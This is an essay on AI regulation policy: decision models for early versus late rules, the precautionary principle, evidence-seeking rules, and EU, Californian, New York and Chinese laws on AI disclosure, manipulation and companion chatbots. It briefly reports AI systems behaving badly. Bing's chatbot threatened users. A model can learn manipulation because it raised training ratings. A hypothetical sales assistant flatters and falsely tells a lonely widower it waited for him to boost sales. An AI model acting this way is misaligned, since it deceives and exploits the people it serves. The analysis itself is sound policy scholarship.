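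Waiting also has option value only if people learn something while they wait, and they can learn some of what they need to know about AI only by using it. A government that tried AI tutors in ten schools, for example, could compare the pupils' exam results with those elsewhere. It would learn little about the tutors if it kept them out of every school.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a technology, such as generative AI, that raises productivity in many sectors but that people may misuse. Society learns only over time how serious the risk of misuse is. In this model, the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster.

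The model also implies, surprisingly, that faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the damage from misuse is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. This is because waiting a year gives up only this year's gains, which are still small. A society loses much more if it turns out to be stuck with a dangerous technology ten years from now, when the technology is far more powerful.

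In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear some of the damage. A single rule for the whole economy, such as a tax on AI, helps but usually isn't enough, because a mistake in a hospital does more harm than one in an advertising agency. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports the tentative conclusion that AI should be deployed more slowly, with a tax and extra restrictions in particular sectors.

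This result supports early action more than Schwarz's position does, but it depends on the model's assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman didn't measure how much damage AI does, and the case for slowing down is weaker if the damage is small. Their model also describes the best policy for a society that can act on what it learns, an ability Harari thinks AI may destroy.

Other models support acting after harm occurs. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds in a working paper that liability for harm does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. A company that has to compensate the people it hurts has a reason to be careful, even if regulators know less than it does about the risk. Liability could work well when a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, but it would work badly for damage to public debate, because voters could not prove in court what they had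 lost and a company could not compensate a country for losing its ability to govern itself.

### A worked example

A small model shows what Harari and Schwarz would have to disagree about. Early rules cost K, whether or not the danger is real, and they stop a real danger with probability e. If the government waits, it pays for rules only if the danger turns out to be real, which has probability p. In that case it also suffers some harm, h, before it acts, and its late rules work with probability q. If the danger is real and the rules fail, society loses L. The expected costs are

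acting early = K + p(1 − e)L

waiting = p[h + K + (1 − q)L]

The government should act early if the first number is smaller. For example, let K be 10, p be 0.1, h be 5 and L be 200. The units could be billions of dollars.

| Case | e | q | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rules work and late ones usually fail | 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 13.5 |
| Late rules work nearly as well | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 3.5 |
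| Early rules are flawed and late ones usually fail | 0.7 | 0.4 | 16 | 13.5 |
| Early rules work and late ones have a better chance | 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 9.5 |

Harari is right in the first case, even though there is a 90% chance that the danger isn't real. In the second, the danger is just as likely and just as bad, but Schwarz is right because the government can still deal with it later. The Window premise, the claim that effective rules will become harder to make, is true only in the first case. Showing that AI might be very dangerous is therefore not enough to show that governments should hurry.

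The third case depends on the Remedy premise. Early rules there are still much more likely to work than late ones, 70% against 40%, and waiting is nevertheless cheaper. To see why, rearrange the condition for acting early:

p[h + (e − q)L] > (1 − p)K

The right-hand side is the expected waste from regulating a danger that doesn't exist (0.9 × 10 = 9). The left-hand side is the expected saving if the danger is real. With these numbers, early rules are worthwhile only if they are at least 42.5 percentage points more likely to succeed than late rules. In the third case, the difference is only 30 points.

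Less burdensome rules have to meet a much lower standard. If K is 2 instead of 10, an advantage of 6.5 points is enough. A duty to report accidents may therefore be worth adopting on evidence too weak to justify banning a product.

A government that waits can also use the time to improve its chances, for example by hiring people who know how to test AI systems or passing a law that gives regulators access to companies' records. If this raises q from 0.4 to 0.6, the cost of waiting falls by 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 4, from 13.5 to 9.5. For a government that was going to wait anyway, the preparation is worthwhile if it costs less than 4. For one that could have adopted perfect early rules at a cost of 10, it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.5, because the lowest available cost falls from 10 to 9.5.

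### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows p, the chance that the danger is real, and small differences in it determine whether acting early or waiting is better. In the first case, acting early has the lower expected loss if p exceeds about 7.4%. The expected loss from waiting is only 1.35 if p is 1%, but 27 if p is 20%.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this way of making policy altogether. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. The downsides of each policy are just as uncertain, and a restriction might even increase the danger it was meant to reduce. They are right that the model can't determine what a government should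 do, but two people can still use it to find out whether they disagree about the danger or about whether Congress could respond to it in 2030.

The values of q are also guesses, because nobody has measured whether late rules would fail. The American elections and state laws of 2025 and 2026 suggest that voters and legislatures could still respond to AI.

The model also overstates the benefits of waiting, because it assumes that a government will find out whether the danger is real if it waits. In practice, the government might regulate late in response to a false alarm, or miss a slow harm completely.

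The choice is also less final than it is in the model. Suppose a government adopts the flawed early rules in the third case and, if they fail, tries again with the same costs and chances as a government that waited. Its expected cost is 10 + 0.1 × 0.3 × (5 + 10 + 120) = 14.05, almost as low as the 13.5 for waiting. This result depends on lawmakers being willing to try again. Some may think they have already dealt with AI, and companies that have paid to comply with the first law may oppose a second one.

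K has to cover everything people lose because of a rule, including medicines that arrive late and things they are no longer free to say or build. Some of these losses are hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that objection applies even if the expected loss is small. The model also treats society as one person, so it leaves out who would gain power from the rules.

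### The precautionary principle

Some governments use the precautionary principle when they can't agree on how likely a harm is. According to Gee, in *More or less precaution?*, it grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, and many laws and constitutions now include it. In its mild form, which governments endorsed at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. In its strictest form, nobody may do anything that might endanger the public until they prove it safe.

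Winter and Bullock call the strict version bad policy because it ignores the harm a rule can cause. In the 1970s, for example, American scientists worried that nitrites, the preservatives in bacon, formed chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, so a ban might also have killed people. The Department of Agriculture instead made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the chemicals.

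Defenders of strict precaution sometimes reply that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI could also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and that if democracies stopped AI research, authoritarian states would probably continue it. If developing AI and stopping it both carry a tiny chance of infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite either way, so we can't choose between them by comparing expected losses.

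The mild version is easier to defend, but it doesn't establish which measures are cost-effective. It excludes Schwarz's advice only where someone has a good rule to propose.

### How often precaution was a mistake

Critics of precaution say that it produces needless rules. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. Scientists still hadn't settled whether another third were real. Most of the others were alarms that no government had acted on, or cases where avoiding one risk would have created another.

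Only four were clear regulatory mistakes:

- a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin
- the long American reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. They found only four false alarms among 88 cases, partly because their definition was narrow. A case counted only if a government had acted and strong evidence later showed that the risk didn't exist. A very expensive rule against a real but tiny risk would not count, although many critics complain about such rules. The 88 cases also came mainly from the critics' own books, so they aren't a random sample of regulations. Hansen and Tickner didn't use the same method to count ignored warnings, so the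 comparison is rough.

Some of the cases they left open, such as genetically modified organisms, may also have changed since. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no evidence that foods from genetically modified crops were less safe to eat than other foods. A new review might class strict European rules on these crops as a false alarm on food safety alone.

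The swine flu case is the most useful for AI. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus that resembled the one from the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying he wanted to "gamble on the side of caution". The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. They had reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

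One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an outbreak. This would have been a way to wait while raising q. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would take too long, because during the 1957 flu people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. But the advisory committee never properly discussed storing the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong at the time, given how many people might have died, but they criticise officials for paying too little attention to dissent, including a British test on six volunteers that suggested the virus was mild.

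### Rules that may have cost more than the danger

Opponents of early AI rules most often cite the example of nuclear power. Winter and Bullock think that regulation made it too expensive to compete and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. If they are right, excessive caution caused far more deaths than the accidents it was meant to prevent.

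Hansen and Tickner don't count nuclear power as a false alarm. They argue that nuclear waste and the possibility of a major accident were real problems, and that the American industry was in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By September 1974, electricity companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned plants, and fourteen months later they had delayed 122. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. But safety rules also add to the cost of building a plant, so the economic and regulatory explanations for the industry's trouble overlap.

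Too much caution does more harm when the alternatives are worse or unavailable. Saccharin's warning label did little harm because shoppers could buy other sweeteners, and food companies could replace irradiation with better hygiene. But countries that built fewer reactors often burned more coal. A rule that makes a medical chatbot unavailable does much more harm to someone who can't afford a doctor than to someone who can see one tomorrow.

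Early rules can also miss their target. Winter and Bullock mention the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on copying music at home. Personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. In the model, such a rule has a low e.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, cites encryption as another warning. In the 1990s the American government feared criminals would hide their messages, so it restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The case shows that a government can overestimate a danger, but also that a country can reverse a mistaken early rule, which weakens the argument that such rules are permanent.

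### Social media, where the rules came late

Harari's main example of waiting too long to regulate is social media. Facebook opened in 2004, and governments mostly let it grow before regulating it. The European Union passed its Digital Services Act in 2022, and Australia began barring children under 16 from major platforms in December 2025. These laws show that late regulation is possible, though it is too early to tell how well it works.

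Researchers still disagree about how much harm there was to prevent. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in teenagers' well-being. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used a better test in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Because Facebook reached American colleges one at a time, they could compare students who already had it with students who didn't. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health.

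The political evidence is also mixed. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterms. Those who left became slightly happier and held less polarised views on policy, but knew less about the news. Around the 2020 election, other researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. After three months, these users were no less polarised. This counts against Harari's claim that the algorithms divided America, but doesn't refute it, because the experiment changed the feeds of a few people for a few months and the claim is about a whole country over a decade.

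The college study appeared about 18 years after Facebook began. If a government had waited for evidence this good, a generation would have grown up before it acted. But a law written in 2005 would probably have missed the features that people now worry about most, such as the news feed, which Facebook introduced in 2006, and the "like" button, which it added in 2009. Lawmakers could still have required the company to share data with independent researchers, because that rule doesn't require predicting the harm.

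### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus mainly on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it whatever its cause. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think that people will misuse AI more often than AI will act against everyone's wishes, and that restrictions on developers do little about misuse.

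Suppose a government worries that AI will help terrorists make a biological weapon. It could let only a few licensed companies build powerful models, but this protection fails as soon as someone steals or copies a model. Or it could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which also helps against terrorists who don't use AI. Resilience in public debate includes supporting a free press and teaching people how AI works.

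The Flash Crash of 2010 is also an example of regulation that came after the harm. American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then added limits that interrupt trading when prices move too fast. This is encouraging for anyone who shares Harari's fear about AI in finance. But regulators can respond much more easily to a visible crash than to a slow decline in the quality of public debate.

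Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution in their 2026 essay. They say a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others do with their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A law that a legislature debates for a year would need less justification than an emergency order.

The weakest part of their case is that resilience needs money and cooperation from many government agencies, and they admit that the American government has been bad at providing either. By May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and audits. If Congress fails to build resilience, relying on it means waiting. Harari could also ask how resilience would protect Congress itself, which has to fund it.

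Others object to the prediction behind it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way. A review in Jotwell, a legal journal, points out that the argument against speculative restrictions doesn't apply to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Such laws are compatible even with Schwarz's advice.

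### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before making any rule can prevent people from getting that evidence. The paper appeared two months before *AI as Normal Technology* and responds to earlier arguments for waiting, including those in a book by Narayanan and Kapoor.

When harm is hard to measure, a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has looked for it. Companies also hold much of the evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what went wrong. Less than three months later, Microsoft's chief economist advised governments to wait for evidence of harm. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used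 against them in court.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. S. J. Green, who had run research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is fair as a warning about motives. Casper and colleagues note that five of the 17 signatories of one well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed business interests. But the comparison doesn't show that AI is like tobacco. Industries also ask for evidence when a proposed rule is unnecessary, and historians are less likely to write about those cases.

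Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list 15 aims for process rules, such as registering powerful models, reporting serious incidents and protecting employees who reveal violations.

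They answer the objection that process rules lead to heavier regulation later by saying that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. This is a good answer if the reports are honest and someone reads them. If nobody checks the forms companies fill in, the rules add paperwork and the government learns nothing new. Small developers would also find the paperwork harder than Microsoft would, though most of these rules would apply only to the most powerful models.

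Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them on this point. Their essay supports "evidence-seeking policies", including requirements to report accidents and protection for whistleblowers. The remaining dispute is about restrictions on building or releasing AI systems, where a mistake has much worse consequences.

Winter and Bullock would go further on preparation. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now and spend an almost unlimited amount on their ability to regulate later, since it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. They argue that a particular measure would be worth funding even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. In the worked example, however, the most that preparation could save a waiting government is 0.1 × 0.6 × 200 = 12, by raising q from 0.4 to 1. This limit rises with the size of the possible loss, so their advice makes sense for someone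 who thinks that loss is enormous. But money can't buy experienced AI researchers who don't exist yet, and a prepared government must still be willing to regulate.

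## Rules aimed at influence: disclosure, manipulation bans and limits on companion chatbots

Several governments have already adopted rules against AI influence, most of them before anyone had shown large-scale harm. The least burdensome rule, and the first Harari asked for, requires an AI to disclose that it is an AI. Others ban manipulation or limit chatbots that act as friends and lovers. All of these rules respond to the Influence premise, but they do little about the Rule-setting premise, because a bank's software can turn down a loan without deceiving or flattering anybody.

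| Rule | Status in late November 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (disclosure) | Applies since 2 August 2026, with a later date for some marking | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) (manipulation) | Applies since 2 February 2025 | National authorities |
| California's bot law | Applies since July 2019 | Public prosecutors |
| New York's companion law | Applies since 5 November 2025 | The state attorney general |
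| California's SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Applies since 1 January 2026 | Injured users, by suing |
| California's SB 1119 (children and companion chatbots) | Signed on 10 September 2026; most duties start on 1 July 2027 | Public prosecutors and harmed children |
| China's measures on human-like interaction | Apply since 15 July 2026 | Internet regulators and other agencies |

### Who has to disclose what

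Under Article 50, a company that supplies a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI by their first exchange, unless this is already obvious. It must also put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video its systems generate. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest.

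When the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, it left these duties mostly alone, as Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* points out. The main concession was on marking, where systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published on 20 July, aren't binding, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules (Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*).

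An inspector can check the first duty by opening a chat and reading it. Marks in text are harder to check. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a method that makes a model use words from a secret half of its vocabulary slightly more often, and the half changes with each word. About 50% of the words in ordinary text would come from the secret halves, compared with perhaps 60% in marked text. A marked 200-word letter would have about 120 such words instead of 100, and fewer than one in 300 unmarked letters would have that many. A marked 25-word post would have about 15 instead of 12 or 13, but about one in five unmarked posts would have at least 15. The mark can't reliably identify the short posts that make up much online argument, and anyone can weaken it by rewording the text.

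Article 50 also has exceptions. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as grammar checkers, need not mark their output, but an assistant that writes half of someone's essay probably must. Text about public affairs needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception is sensible for a newspaper, but a political campaign could use it by having an employee read each leaflet. Article 50 would have done little about the 20,000 emails to the Californian air board, even if the board had been in Europe, because the senders wrote to officials and didn't publish anything.

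California's older bot law, as passed in 2018, is narrower. It forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone online in order to sell something or influence a vote. A bot that argues about a ballot measure on abortion would have to identify itself, but Harari's bot, which argues about abortion in general, probably wouldn't.

All these rules work best on companies that regulators can find and that have a reputation to protect. Someone who runs a thousand fake personas to deceive people won't label those personas as AI. Other companies' labels may even help the deceiver, if readers come to assume that anything without a label is human.

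### Whether labels weaken persuasion

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave a third group no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. The study could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

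Other experiments had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author, especially if the alternative was a human expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when they thought an AI, rather than a health agency, had written them. In a third, people thought the source of some advice was less competent when they learned it was an AI, but they were just as willing to use the advice. Labels may lower people's opinion of the author more reliably than they make the argument less persuasive.

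Even a fairly effective label would leave most of the influence in place. A warning of political bias weakened ChatGPT's arguments by 28%. If a label had weakened Gallegos and colleagues' messages by the same proportion, those messages would still have shifted opinions by about 7 points instead of 9.74.

There is little good evidence that disclosure weakens AI's influence. But disclosure is also meant to be honest with people, and it can do that without changing anyone's opinion. A woman who spends her evening arguing about abortion would want to know that her opponent is an AI that has no vote and can't change its mind. She might find its arguments just as convincing and still decide to stop arguing.

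Honesty matters even more where a message counts as evidence of what people want. Learning who wrote an argument about gas heaters doesn't change how good the argument is. But 20,000 letters influence a board partly because they seem to come from 20,000 residents, and they lose that influence once the board learns that they don't. Disclosure is therefore a better response to the Erosion premise than the experiments on persuasion suggest, because it protects a legislature's ability to find out what voters think. But it works only if senders comply, so asking residents to confirm their letters would probably do more than a label.

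### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act goes further and prohibits some influence altogether. Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who sells or uses an AI system, and a regulator would have to establish three things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. It materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
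3. The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) replaces the first test with whether the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

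The company need not have intended any of this, because either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour is enough. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a system that learns to manipulate because manipulation led people to rate it more highly during training. This matters for chatbots that flatter their users, since the company may not have intended the flattery. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to weigh the reasons.

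The harm test makes the ban much less useful against the damage Harari has in mind. Suppose a slanted chatbot shifts a million voters by four points with a mixture of true and false claims. The technique may be deceptive and the effect real, but it is hard to name a person who suffered significant harm by choosing one lawful candidate over another. If the harm is to public debate as a whole, a regulator would have to trace it to one company's system, which researchers can't yet do.

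The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is closer to Harari's concern. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and biological and similar weapons. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer could measure this risk with the kind of persuasion trial that Hackenburg and colleagues ran.

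But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. The code also covers only the most powerful models, and the British trials showed that a campaign could build a persuasive chatbot from a much smaller open model.

### A lonely customer

A borderline case shows how much the tests leave to judgement. Suppose a lonely widower of 74 chats every evening with a European kitchenware shop's AI sales assistant. It praises his taste and tells him it has been waiting all day to talk to him. Over six months, he spends €3,000 on pans he doesn't need.

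The flattery isn't subliminal, because he can read every word. Praise alone is also weak evidence of manipulation, since human sales staff use it too. The claim to have waited for him is stronger evidence, because it is false and gives him a reason to return that has nothing to do with pans. If the shop found that such messages increased sales and kept using them, a regulator could reasonably call the technique manipulative.

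The regulator could ask the shop for a randomised comparison to show that the flattery changed behaviour. Suppose customers with the flattering assistant spend an average of €65 a month, and those with a plain one spend €50. The flattery then adds €15 a month. This doesn't prove that the flattery impaired anyone's judgement, because better photographs of the pans might also add €15. The regulator would need other evidence, such as more of the flattered customers regretting what they bought.

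The last test is significant harm. How serious a loss is depends partly on the person's wealth, and losing €3,000 is serious for a man with only €5,000 in savings. Small losses can also add up. If 100,000 customers each lose €15 a month, the shop gains €1.5 million a month, although no single customer has lost much. The Commission's guidelines let regulators consider the scale of a practice and its accumulated effects, but they don't give a figure for significant harm.

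Loneliness doesn't help the case under Article 5(1)(b) either. Under the guidelines, it isn't a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. A system that exploits it could still break Article 5(1)(a). The widower's age might count, but only if the assistant exploited a weakness that came with it. His best protection may be ordinary EU consumer law, which already bans misleading and aggressive selling and doesn't require significant harm.

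California's companion law would help him less. It excludes a bot used "only for customer service", and it is unclear whether that exclusion still applies to an assistant that asks about his late wife every evening. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) says the line between a companion and a purely functional chatbot may not always be clear. China's measures exclude customer service only where it involves no continuing emotional interaction, so they would probably cover him.

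### Companion chatbots in New York and California

Laws on companion chatbots avoid some of these difficulties by regulating a type of product, so nobody has to prove manipulation in each case. New York's law covers AI systems that act as continuing friends, partners or sources of emotional support. Providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, both at the start and at least every three hours in a long session. They must also respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, for example by giving the number of a crisis line. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws*.

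California's SB 243 requires an AI notice only where a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires a suicide protocol and lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The law defines companion chatbots by what they can do, so a company can't avoid it by calling its product an assistant. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 243 may apply to a chatbot that remembers past conversations and can meet a user's social needs, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

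Definitions like this matter a great deal to companies. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have been trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products.

In September 2026 California replaced SB 243's protections for children with a much stricter law, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies either to determine each user's age or to treat everyone as a child. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some flexibility from age 16. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from:

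- simulating romantic interest in a child
- claiming to be conscious or human
- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going
- encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support
- flattering a child out of proportion to the context

A tester can check for most of these. A company must assess the risks before it releases a new chatbot, and an outside auditor later checks whether it followed the rules. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently let its chatbot flirt with 10,000 children could owe $50 million.

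The timing is weaker. The first audits aren't due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including many of the small ones that specialise in companion chatbots, are exempt until 2032. SB 1119 also seems to repeal the old protections for children on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the new ones start. In between, state companion law would no longer require a break reminder every three hours, though the suicide protocol would remain.

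The benefit of the time limits is also uncertain. Heavy users may talk to chatbots so much because they are already lonely. A two-hour limit could then take away a teenager's comfort without making her less lonely. Reminders that the chatbot is a machine may do even less, because most users already know this.

Neither state appears to have announced a case under its companion law yet. Most of the pressure on companies has come from older laws. Attorneys general of 42 states and territories warned AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" answers may break consumer protection and children's privacy laws, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*. Families also sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after the death of a 14-year-old user who had become attached to one of them. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

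Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October and planned to auction its users' private chats on 1 December. The records come from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026)). Some users had discussed self-harm with characters posing as therapists, and the sale includes the risk scores the company gave users it had flagged, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The only bidder named so far is a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it.

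This material would be close to ideal for anyone who wanted to manipulate these people. SB 1119 will not forbid companies to sell what children tell a companion chatbot until July 2027. The 42 attorneys general who oppose the sale therefore have to rely on general privacy laws and the company's promise not to sell personal information.

### China's rules and what happened next

China has gone furthest in regulating what companion chatbots may do to adults. Five government bodies issued measures in April 2026 that took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude tools for work, study and customer service, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Chatbots may not "excessively cater to users" or induce emotional dependence in ways that damage real relationships (CNA's *'Like my lover'*). They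 also may not lead users into unreasonable decisions by manipulating their feelings.

Platforms must remind people of the time after two hours of continuous use and step in when someone seems dependent or in extreme distress. They can't offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator.

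China's fines are small. The highest is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for serious harm to life or health, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, a Turkish report that draws on Bloomberg. California's maximum penalty for intentionally breaking the rules with two children is about the same. But Chinese regulators can also close a service or stop it from registering users, and companies appeared to take these powers seriously.

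Three of the largest chatbot apps, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, stopped letting users create their own characters. Smaller companion apps had started to change earlier, after newspaper reporters found sexualised characters and age checks that anyone could skip. Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) reports that regulators in Hangzhou told one app, EchoMe, to withdraw from app stores in May, and that it was still missing in late July. The article also quotes a commentator who says that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 illegal AI characters. Another app added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters after 15 July, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

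The large companies removed more than the measures required. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, told the same newspaper that they couldn't check every character their users had made, so they closed the whole feature to be safe. She thinks the hardest problem is that nobody has defined the thresholds, such as how much use counts as addiction or how upset a user must be before an employee has to step in. When a rule is this vague and the regulator can close the business, a company has good reason to remove harmless products along with harmful ones.

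Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and told the Associated Press that she cried for days after losing him because of the rule (WTOP News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026)). Her grief shows how attached people can become, which is what worried the regulators, but it also shows that the rule hurt someone whom the chatbot may not have harmed. Other users tried to rebuild their companions in different apps by uploading old conversations.

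After a month, a student told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the new reminders helped her keep track of time. The newspaper also reported that some minors had found ways around the age checks (*New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026)). Nobody has published evidence on whether people have become less dependent on chatbots or see their friends more. Yao Rong, an education professor in Shanghai, argues that pop-ups don't prove a platform has done its duty, and that regulators should ask whether the product's design keeps drawing people back (People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026)).

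China's experience is some evidence against the Window premise. Millions of people were already using these services, yet large companies withdrew popular features about three months after the government published its measures. But Harari had accepted that an authoritarian government might regulate AI late, and China's example does not show that a divided democracy could do the same.

### The free-speech objection

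The Chinese measures also show why many people distrust bans on manipulation. The same rules that protect users from emotional dependence prohibit content that incites subversion of state power. Some Chinese people suspect that the government restricted virtual boyfriends because it wants women to have more children. This is unproven, but a government that can decide which feelings a chatbot may encourage could use that power for its own ends.

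In the United States the objection is also legal, because the First Amendment limits how government may regulate speech. *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, from the free-speech group FIRE, argues against SB 1119 by pointing to a 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors. The court held that interactive games are speech, and that protecting children doesn't give a state a general power to decide which ideas reach them. FIRE argues that chatbot answers deserve the same protection, because developers make expressive choices when they train a model. It also asks how anyone would know what counts as excessive praise.

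One reply is that a chatbot's output may not be speech in the constitutional sense, since no person chose the words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at an early stage of the lawsuit over the 14-year-old's death. Because the case settled, no higher court will use it to decide the question. But if chatbot answers had no protection at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and people who wanted to read that criticism would lose access to it.

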